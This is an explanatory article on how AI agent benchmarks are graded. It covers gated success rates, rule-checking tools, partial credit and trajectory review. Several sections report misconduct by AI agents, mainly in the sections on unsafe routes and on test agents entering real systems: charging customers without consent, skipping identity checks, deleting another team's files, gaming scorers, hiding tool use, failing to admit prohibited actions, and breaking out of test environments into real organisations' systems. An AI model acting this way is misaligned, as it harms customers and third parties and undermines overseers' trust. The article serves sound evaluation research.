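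In another task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the airline won't cancel, and then asks to add insurance. Mistral told her she could add insurance only when booking. The readers called this a made-up rule, but it is in the airline policy that Yao and colleagues published. When GPT-5 refused the same request, the readers called the refusal correct.

Mistral's run still broke the rules despite both mistakes. The agent charged Rossi more than he had agreed to and offered the other customer a flight it had never looked up. The 94% to 95% figure therefore shows that most flagged runs contained at least one real breach, but not that every listed breach was real.

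### Faults in the benchmark

The simulated customer caused some of the apparent breaches. In its conversation about the family emergency, GPT-5 refused each request that the policy ruled out, then offered a new booking that the policy allowed. The customer accepted in a message that also contained the signal to end the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. The judge marked it down for promising something it didn't do. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark.

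The timing also saved GPT-5 from a fail. If it had made the booking, the database would have changed, and the grader expected no change. (GPT-5 did commit one clear breach in this run, when it tried to transfer the customer after she had refused a transfer.)

The customer also ended the conversation too early in two of the Mistral cases that Cao and colleagues describe in detail. In both cases, they treat the missing action as the agent's failure and as evidence of a systematic weakness in Mistral. The missing actions should not count against Mistral if they don't count against GPT-5, though both runs had other serious faults. In one, the agent presented the price for one passenger, $1,197, as the total for three.

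Simulated customers often make errors. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. The rate was 16% in their telecom tasks, where the customer's tools and the phone's state limit what the customer can do.

### AgentPex and the rule about talking while using a tool

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher rate of rule-breaking. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules and then checks each conversation against them. They ran it on 424 conversations from τ²-Bench. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score.

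Most of this comes from one rule in the policy, which tells the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Breaking it accounted for 449 of 723 recorded violations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it in 128 of its 140 conversations. Even if the other 12 were all among the 58 perfect conversations, at least 46 of the perfect ones must have included this violation. AgentPex could therefore have flagged at most two of the 48 for other reasons alone.

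In one of these conversations, a customer with overlapping flights asked the agent to cancel two bookings. The agent wrote that it would go ahead and cancelled them in the same message. The customer got what she had asked for. AgentPex also flagged a remark that her itinerary "now makes more sense" and the agent's failure to reopen the bookings afterwards. Reopening them might have been prudent, but this step came from a plan the language model had written for the task, and the airline policy published with τ-bench doesn't require it.

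A long list of rules makes a violation likely even for a careful agent. For this conversation, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its actions. If an agent had a 99% chance of following each of the 104 rules, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in 35% of conversations. Some rules also overlap, so AgentPex can penalise one act twice.

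The evidence that AgentPex's findings are accurate is limited. Sharma and colleagues asked people to check 13 flagged evaluations, all from telecom, and found no false alarms. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

### Which breaches would matter

The number of violations is a poor guide to the harm they could do, even leaving aside harm to third parties, which the next section covers. These examples come from the two studies:

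| What the agent did | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight leaving at 11 p.m. | The customer waits six hours at the airport |
| GPT-5 saw that a customer had regular membership but called her a Gold member in a note to a human colleague | The airline may pay compensation she isn't entitled to |
| o4-mini made changes to accounts without verifying the customer's identity (7 instances) | A stranger could change someone's account |
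| Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the customer while calling a tool (449 instances) | Usually nothing the customer would notice |
| An agent added $248 and $259 correctly without the calculator tool | None |

A company might still care about the rule on simultaneous messages, because its software might mishandle them or an agent might announce that a refund has gone through before the tool reports an error. But seven skipped identity checks are far more worrying than 449 such messages, and scores that don't reflect this can mislead. On AgentPex's measure of whether agents perform steps in the right order, o4-mini scored 80.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.2, although o4-mini was the only model to skip the identity check.

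Multiplying ones and zeros has the same weakness. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every breach as equally disqualifying, and suggest weighting breaches by risk in future. Either of two policy errors they list for Kimi is enough to turn a pass into a fail. One is a false claim that customers have 48 hours to cancel for free, which could cost someone a fare. The other is a statement that basic economy flights can't be modified, which left out the exception for cabin upgrades.

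The rates are much lower if we count only breaches of policy compliance, which mostly concern what the agent did or offered to do. In the airline tasks, the readers found such breaches in 13 of GPT-5's roughly 120 passes (11%), 14 of Kimi's 96 (15%) and 23 of Mistral's 80 (29%), compared with 27%, 38% and 78% under the full gate.

The lower figures are not necessarily the right ones, because they include some unnecessary transfers to human staff and can leave out misstatements as serious as the wrong departure time. A company would do better to decide in advance which breaches it can't accept, such as charging without consent or misquoting a price, and count the others separately.

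### Other rules, other rates

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. It checked runs on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench against rules written as code, and found that 1 of 152 passes (1%) in one set of runs and 10 of 189 (5%) in another broke a rule. The paper's explanation is that a forbidden change to the records usually also makes the final database wrong, so the ordinary grader has already failed the run. This fits the difference between rules that affect the database and rules about the conversation. The rate also depends on the model. In earlier runs by Gemma-4-26B, 17 of 98 passes (17%) broke a coded rule.

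The rate is higher on the telecom tasks. For *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that guides agents through a company's procedures, two researchers independently drew up rules from the policy and the technical-support manual, including rules about the order of steps. Even with the system's guidance, 52 of 142 successful runs (37%) broke the procedure. A telecom grader that checks only the final conditions can't detect a step taken out of order, though the customer may not mind if the phone works.

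In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, many of the rules plainly matter. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across all runs, successful or not, the most common permission failure was sharing a patient's information without consent. As in the retail tasks, the models ranked differently when graded on outcome alone than when rule-following also counted.

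### OpenClawBench: unreliable steps in ordinary tool use

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, looked for a similar gap outside customer service, on a much larger scale. They ran six open-weight models in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools, on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Of 31,264 runs, 31,135 passed the tasks' own check. A language model labelled 2,904 of the passing runs (9.3%) as anomalous.

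The labels cover five kinds of problem:

- The agent lacks a tool or ability that it needs, but goes ahead anyway.
- It changes something before settling an important ambiguity.
- It commits to a conclusion on weak evidence.
- It creates or changes a file before doing enough checking.
- It ignores an error and moves on to riskier actions.

The check seems to exclude very little, since 99.6% of the runs passed it. The 9.3% anomaly rate among passing runs is therefore close to the rate among all runs, and it provides little evidence about how often a strict final-state grader would miss a bad process.

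The labels are also uncertain. Two people independently labelled 300 of the runs. They initially disagreed about whether 22 of them were anomalous, and after settling those disagreements they found 25 anomalies (8.3%). In a later version of the language model's labels, all 25 were marked as anomalous, but so were 20 runs that the people considered normal.

Many of these anomalies would not be corrupt successes in the sense used for τ-bench, because the agent had no company policy to break. In one recurring pattern, an agent creates a document with a marked blank for a missing detail, then asks the user to supply it. Liu and colleagues label this an anomaly because the agent changed a file before settling the ambiguity, but they list it among the borderline cases. A user who wanted a draft might not object.

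## Unsafe routes to a correct result

When an agent broke the rules in the customer-service tests, the customer and the company stood to lose. An agent can also complete a task at the expense of people who have no part in it, such as a colleague whose files it deletes. A final-state check can miss this kind of harm if it falls outside the part of the environment that the grader inspects, if the agent undoes it before the end, or if it consists only of reading or disclosing information. The check can also miss a serious risk that the agent took but that happened to do no damage this time.

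### Four ways harm escapes the check

If an agent has to free space on a shared disk and the grader measures only the free space at the end, the agent passes whether it deletes its own temporary files or another team's work. A grader that compared the final disk with an earlier copy would detect the missing files, but computers constantly write logs and temporary files, so the evaluator would also have to decide which changes are acceptable. If the agent emails a stranger or alters a record at another company, the effect may be entirely outside the environment the evaluator can inspect.

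Harm that the agent undoes is harder to detect. Suppose an agent can't copy a folder of customer records, so it makes the folder public, copies the records and makes the folder private again. The final settings are correct, but for a few minutes anyone could have read the records. This is the same problem as the revoked approvals in *NFTBench*, and an evaluator can detect it only from a record of the run. The evaluator still has to judge whether the temporary change did any harm, since an agent that deletes a file by mistake and restores it a second later may have harmed nobody.

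Final-state grading can miss privacy violations because reading or copying data doesn't change it. An agent can open a colleague's medical letter to find out when she is free for a meeting, or paste a confidential client list into an outside translation service, without altering either document.

Evaluators can detect unauthorised reading if the environment records it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for agents that train machine-learning models, where an agent can raise its score by reading test data it should not see. Each run takes place in a fresh workspace that logs which files the agent opens and tracks the changes the agent makes. Evaluators can tell from the log that the agent opened a file, but not whether it used the contents. The environment has to keep the log because an agent's own account of its work may be false (covered in "Should evaluators review trajectories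 as well as outcomes?").

Finally, an agent may act dangerously without causing harm. Suppose it deletes an old database without checking whether anyone still uses it, and nobody does. The final state is the same as if it had checked first. If skipping the check destroys something important 2% of the time, 20 test runs have a 67% chance of causing no damage, but a company that runs the task 1,000 times a month should expect about 20 losses a month.

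According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe that harm would be, not what the model is capable of doing. For the database, an evaluator could judge the agent's decision by what the agent knew at the time. The evaluator could also set up the test so that carelessness does damage, for example by making sure someone is using the database. The harm would then appear in the final state, where an ordinary grader can check for it.

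User reports suggest that misbehaviour without lasting damage is common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 incidents from public posts, sorted by a language model. It includes 622 reports of destructive actions. The severity ratings for the whole collection are:

| Severity | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% |
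| Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 0.7% |

The reports are unverified and cover only problems that people noticed, so the figures don't indicate how often agents misbehave. Still, in about two-fifths of these incidents, a check for damage would probably have found nothing.

### Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train models on them.

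*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores software components so teams don't have to rebuild them. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, but a grader that measured only free space would have passed it.

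The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are the results for nine of the 20 models:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

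Models from the same developer can differ greatly. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The order among the best models is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that kind of uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models.

Like an average pass rate, an average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so buyers can check the ones closest to their intended work. He also reports that the company funds its own public tests, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

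### Three kinds of behaviour in one percentage

Gray Swan calls the benchmark "Reward Hacking", but it covers more than exploiting a scoring system. Faisal lists three kinds of behaviour that count:

- tampering with the scorer
- reaching a goal in a way that undermines it
- crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross.

The agent in the build cache freed the space, as its task required, but deleted another team's file. An agent that rewrites its own score does no such damage, but it hasn't done the task. Both count toward the same percentage, so we can't tell from Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% how often it would delete someone else's work. Gray Swan files the whole benchmark under "loss of control", which it classes as a catastrophic risk alongside chemical and biological misuse. That label seems strong for some of what the benchmark counts, although an agent that ignores limits on small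 tasks may ignore them on larger ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a similarly broad definition in its cybersecurity tests. It counts an agent as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model it tested attempted this in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit what they had done when testers questioned them afterwards. These rates include attempts, so they can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

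Whether an action is out of scope can depend on how the evaluator words the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further attempts. A model trained to use tools might reasonably have counted them as part of its ability until the definition ruled this out.

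Harm to other people depends less on how the instructions are worded. Deleting the second team's file harms that team under any wording, although a clear rule against deleting files in use might have prevented the deletion.

### Completion under policy

Evaluators can build such rules into the score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use websites, does this with completion under policy (CuP). Similar to the gated success rate for customer-service agents, CuP counts a run as a success only if the agent completes the task and breaks none of the policies that apply to it. The plain completion rate minus CuP is the share of all tasks that the agent completed while breaking a policy.

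In an invented example, one agent completes 40 of 100 tasks but breaks a policy in 15 of them, and another completes 25 and breaks no policies. Both have a CuP of 25%. The first agent's success rate is 15 points higher than its CuP, so it needs better control. The second has no such gap and needs more skill. Readers need the plain success rate as well as CuP to tell these cases apart, as they do with SPL in robot navigation.

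The benchmark pairs 375 business-style tasks with 3,057 policy templates, or about eight per task. CuP fell from 18.2% to 7.1% when a task had more than five active policies. Some of that drop is expected because each extra policy is another chance to fail, as with AgentPex's long lists of rules. Tasks with many policies may also be harder to complete, even ignoring the policies. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

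*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measures the same kind of gap in cybersecurity, with a ban on cheating as the only policy. The study ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the baseline instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

CuP can cover all four kinds of hidden harm, but only if someone writes a suitable policy in advance and the evaluator checks it against the right evidence. An evaluator that looks only at the final contents of private files can't detect whether an agent broke a rule against opening them. A rule that an agent must check whether a database is in use before deleting it can catch a risky deletion that did no damage, but only if the evaluator has a record that shows whether the agent checked.

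Like SPL, CuP gives every failed run a 0, whether the agent gave up immediately or deleted another team's files before failing. To measure how often an agent does harm, an evaluator has to count breaches in every run, including the failed ones.

### When test agents entered real systems

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an agent's route can cause serious harm. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

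Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers these three cases and a fourth that the company found later. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its released models.

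The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

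A grader that checks only for the flag would pass any run in which the agent submitted the right one, even if the agent had entered a real company's systems along the way. If the agent entered those systems but didn't submit the flag, the grader would fail the run. That fail could be more misleading than the pass, because on a test of dangerous capabilities it would count as evidence that the model can't carry out the attack, even though the model had just broken into a real organisation.

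A run is less worrying if the agent believed it was attacking a simulation than if it knew the victim was real. The institute's researchers said in August that they were not yet sure when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) does not treat the false premise as a full excuse for the models. It attributes the incidents partly to Anthropic's failure to keep the tests secure, but it also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The organisations involved had not authorised the access, whatever the models believed.

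Evidence of the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026, was in the transcripts, but Anthropic did not identify the incident until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

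That result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, the kind of harm the scan was designed to find. But an agent could delete a colleague's file on a shared disk without contacting any outside address, so the initial scan could have missed its transcript.

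## Sound work that fails at the last step

Final-state grading can also be too harsh, as with the support agent that does everything right except process the refund. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so this problem grows as benchmarks move to work that takes people hours.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out the longest task that the agent completes with probability s:

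H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.5% makes half as many errors and can handle tasks twice as long. On a 100-step task, its pass rate rises from 37% to 61%. That matters to a user who needs the whole task done, but someone who saw only the pass rate might think the agent had gained a new ability, when it had only become slightly more reliable at each step.

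The formula also predicts that most failed runs first go wrong well before the end. At 99% per step, only about 6% of failed 100-step runs would have their first error in the last ten steps.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a constant, independent success rate and an agent that never corrects its mistakes. An agent that notices and repairs its errors will do better than the formula predicts. The researchers tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total, which required no planning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Planting errors in the record of earlier turns also lowered accuracy on later ones, except in models that reason before they answer.

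*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time instead of steps. If the risk of failure is constant per minute of human work, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In Zhao's four experiments, two models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long, partly because the longer task came with a longer prompt. The table therefore illustrates how errors add up but doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

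### When experts checked the graders of web agents

Some of the failures a benchmark reports are grading errors. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) looked for these errors by comparing expert verdicts with the official rule-based checks of five web-agent benchmarks. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents running on four models. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and agents' written reasoning, and decided whether each run had achieved its goal.

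The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, and the experts agreed with 83.8% of the runs that the rules passed. So for every 100 runs that the experts accepted, the rules accepted 56 of the same runs and about 11 that the experts had rejected. The wrongly accepted runs offset some of the missed ones, but the rules still counted about a third fewer successes than the experts did.

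| Model | WebArena, experts | WebArena, rules | Overall, experts | Overall, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 22.3% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 17.0% | 13.3% |

The overall figures cover all five benchmarks for every model except Llama 3.3. The researchers left it out of VisualWebArena because that benchmark requires image input, which Llama 3.3 can't process.

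The errors changed the ranking as well as the scores. The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL overall, while the rules put it three points behind.

Disagreement between experts probably does not explain the gap. A second expert reviewed GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites modeled on real ones, and agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases. Even if the second expert had been stricter in every disagreement, the success rate would have been about 32%, still above the 25.6% from rule-based grading.

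The rules correctly counted 92% of the successful runs as successes on WorkArena, which has 18 basic office tasks, but 38.5% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones. These results come from 2025 agents and older benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how strict a newer grader is.

### Finished and nearly finished

The experts judged each run as either a success or a failure, so the 44% of successful runs that the rules rejected had completed the task, not just come close. In one of these runs, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name.

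Other runs came close but did not finish. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped. In another task, an agent had the driving time between two places on its screen but reported that the task was impossible. The experts failed both runs, although an LLM judge passed them. (The next section covers the accuracy of such judges.)

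When an agent completes a task correctly but is marked as failing, the grader needs to be improved. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, searched for correct solutions that its checks would mark down, for example over harmless differences in formatting, and then loosened the check, tightened the instructions or dropped the task. A better grader would still fail the agent that left the cereal in the cart without buying it. To give that agent some credit, the evaluator has to decide how much an unfinished purchase should count.

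### Progress rate

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, gave credit for unfinished work with a measure called the progress rate. They divided most tasks into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent must open the fridge, take out an egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. The progress rate after t steps is:

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

K is the number of subgoals, and f is 1 if state sᵢ matches subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. An agent that washes the egg and then strays from the task scores 0.75. Like oracle success in robot navigation, the measure depends on the best point the agent reached, not where it ended.

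GPT-4 had a success rate of 47.9% and an average progress rate of 70.0%. The measure was most useful for weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b succeeded on only 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Four of the researchers rated the progress of sample runs without seeing the automatic scores, and the two sets of scores correlated above 0.95 on every kind of task they checked. This is good evidence that the measure captures what its designers meant by progress, but they had also written the subgoals.

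### Milestones in tasks that take hours

*OSWorld 2.0* is one of two benchmarks from 2026 that score milestones in much longer work. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts in several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and the grader checks them all in the final state, so the agent can complete them in any order.

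Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, took a similar approach to 46 command-line tasks, with a time limit of 90 minutes. The score is a weighted average of the subtask scores:

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the score for subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
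| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | Grok 4.5 | 19.6% | 51% |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 25% |

The gap between the two columns shows how much the choice of score matters, even though developers have since released newer versions of all these models. The choice can also change the models' ranking, as it does for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

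Partial scores separate near misses from runs that made little progress. Across 17 models, Li and colleagues counted 50 runs that scored at least 0.95, 90 that scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 that scored below 0.05. Kimi K2.6 never reached 0.95, but it had five near misses, the best at 0.94. Ten of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so a strict pass rate would have tied them at zero. A developer comparing two versions of a weak model could see the partial score improve long before either version passed a task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that scoring the same run at several points also shows whether progress continues, stalls or disappears.

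Most failures in these benchmarks did not happen at the last step, however. If each completed task counts as 100%, Opus 4.8 averaged only 43% on the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks it didn't complete. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, most unresolved runs timed out, and those runs had average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues found 14 "false finishes", in which an agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75. Seven of these came from different models on the same task, all scoring between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The models may all have overlooked the same requirement, or the check for it may have been too strict, and someone would have to read the runs to find out.

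### What a partial score can hide

A partial score needs an agreed list of steps. Ma and colleagues labelled theirs by hand and rewrote about 5% of the problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. *DynSTEER* has a language model draft several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in most of them. This allows more variety, but an agent with an unusual, better plan could still skip a milestone that most of the drafts included. Checking only the final state avoids prescribing a route, though the designers still decide which results count and how much each is worth.

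Those weights can understate the importance of a task's last step. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that does everything except send the finished report scores 96%, which would pass at the 0.95 threshold Li and colleagues use for their main pass rate. Their designers can give the final goal more weight, but the threshold still affects the results. Grok 4.5 passed 13 tasks at 0.95 and nine when a perfect score was required.

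A high partial score also doesn't mean that little work remains. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, but Opus completed more tasks and used about four times as many output tokens. The easy checkpoints may come quickly, and the last few may take most of the effort. A run can also look nearly right because of many small successes while resting on a basic misunderstanding, as can failing software repairs that stay close to a known route.

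Partial credit can favour agents that don't finish. In *AgentBoard*, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% versus 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% versus 10.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks that used tools. They see this as a quirk that the progress rate rightly ignores. That is reasonable if the software around the agent could easily detect that the work is done, but if nobody can tell whether the agent has finished, issuing the command is part of the task.

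Another weakness of giving credit for the best point reached is that the agent keeps the credit after undoing the work. In *PartHackBench*, Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026) took 14 partly completed runs and reversed a finished step in each. A score based on the best point never fell, while one based on the current state fell every time. Both results follow from how the scores work, but failing to register lost work would be a serious fault in a benchmark where agents can delete what they have made.

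### When a final slip should count in full

Suppose an agent prepares a payment correctly in 19 steps and then sends the money to the wrong account. A score of 95% would be absurd, since the customer would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. But if an agent writes a correct email and leaves it in the drafts folder, the user can still find it and send it. Unless a deadline has passed, partial credit describes that result fairly well.

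How much a final error should count depends mainly on whether it does harm, whether someone can undo it, and whether the user is likely to notice. It should count in full if it moves money, discloses private information or destroys something, however good the earlier work was. It should also count in full when the evaluator wants to know how often a user can rely on the finished result. A partial score is more useful for finding out what an agent still needs to learn, and an evaluator can report both scores.

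Rupawalla's *Bank-World* gives partial credit but reduces the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. In one task, an agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments added up to $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much at the expense of the other two. A check of the total would have passed all 15. In another task, an agent saw that a revised request was still awaiting approval and transferred $51,800 anyway, although it had permission for only $43,650.

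Much of a task can remain after an agent makes the right main decision. The agent reached an acceptable decision in 574 attempts at single-turn banking tasks, but it left required actions undone in 173 of them (30%). An evaluator who graded only the decision would have missed these omissions.

A strict rule can also give very different errors the same score. In five attempts at a loan repayment, GPT-6.1 Sol paid the correct amount, $33,953.34, but its approval was for $20.47 more. It should have asked for a new approval, and Rupawalla's rule gives these attempts zero, the same as the unauthorised $51,800 transfer. A bank may have good reason to insist on exact approvals, but a developer deciding what to fix first would need to know which of the two errors the agent had made.

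## Should evaluators review trajectories as well as outcomes?

A trajectory can show that a pass was unearned, that a failed run was nearly right or that the task was broken. But reading trajectories costs money, and the language models that do most of the reading make mistakes. The evidence favours reviewing at least some trajectories whenever someone will rely on the score. The case is weaker for letting a model's judgement of the trajectory change the score automatically, or for training an agent on that judgement.

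### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then used GPT-5 to check 2,184 of the logs, from four benchmarks, against written rules about what to flag.

Reviewing trajectories has revealed some false credit. On AssistantBench, a set of web research questions, agents came across the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases, though some did not use them. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce a published study by running its code, one agent couldn't get a script to work and typed invented values into it.

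The logs also help to explain failures, but only if the evaluator compares them with successes:

| Benchmark | What GPT-5 flagged | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | An answer without full support from the agent's searches | 67% | 45% |
| CORE-Bench | A final report in the wrong format | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | An obstacle in the environment, such as a package that would not install | 40% | 11% |
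| SciCode (scientific programming) | An error when calling a tool | 98% | 100% |

Tool errors occurred in every successful SciCode run and nearly every failed one, so someone who read only the failed runs might mistakenly blame them. The obstacles on CORE-Bench are a better candidate for a cause of failure, since they were almost four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. But Kapoor and colleagues say they can't tell whether removing an obstacle would have let the agent finish. They would have to restart each run from that point to find out.

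In the AssistantBench row, nearly half of the successful runs gave an answer that the agent's research did not fully support, so some of those answers were probably guesses.

Agents that checked their results had a higher success rate, by a relative 13% on CORE-Bench and 87% on SciCode. More capable models may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking helped. It is still a reason to be wary of efficiency scores that count every check as waste.

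The review's most useful discovery was a leak in the evaluation itself. The official software for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes an agent that receives a few worked examples before it starts. The logs showed that these examples came from the test set, which the scores alone would not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded the results.

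### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost no agent passed and on which the stronger agents did relatively badly. They then had language models read the runs alongside the expected answers, and checked each question by hand. They concluded that 25 tasks were faulty. Nine had an expected result that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

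Dropping these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Almost all of the increase comes from the smaller denominator, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks and 40.0% of 25 is 10. The agents had scored close to zero on the removed tasks. Because the researchers began their search with low-scoring tasks, removing them was bound to raise the average, so the 40.0% is only as reliable as the manual checks. Another research group had independently found many of the same faults, which lends those checks some support.

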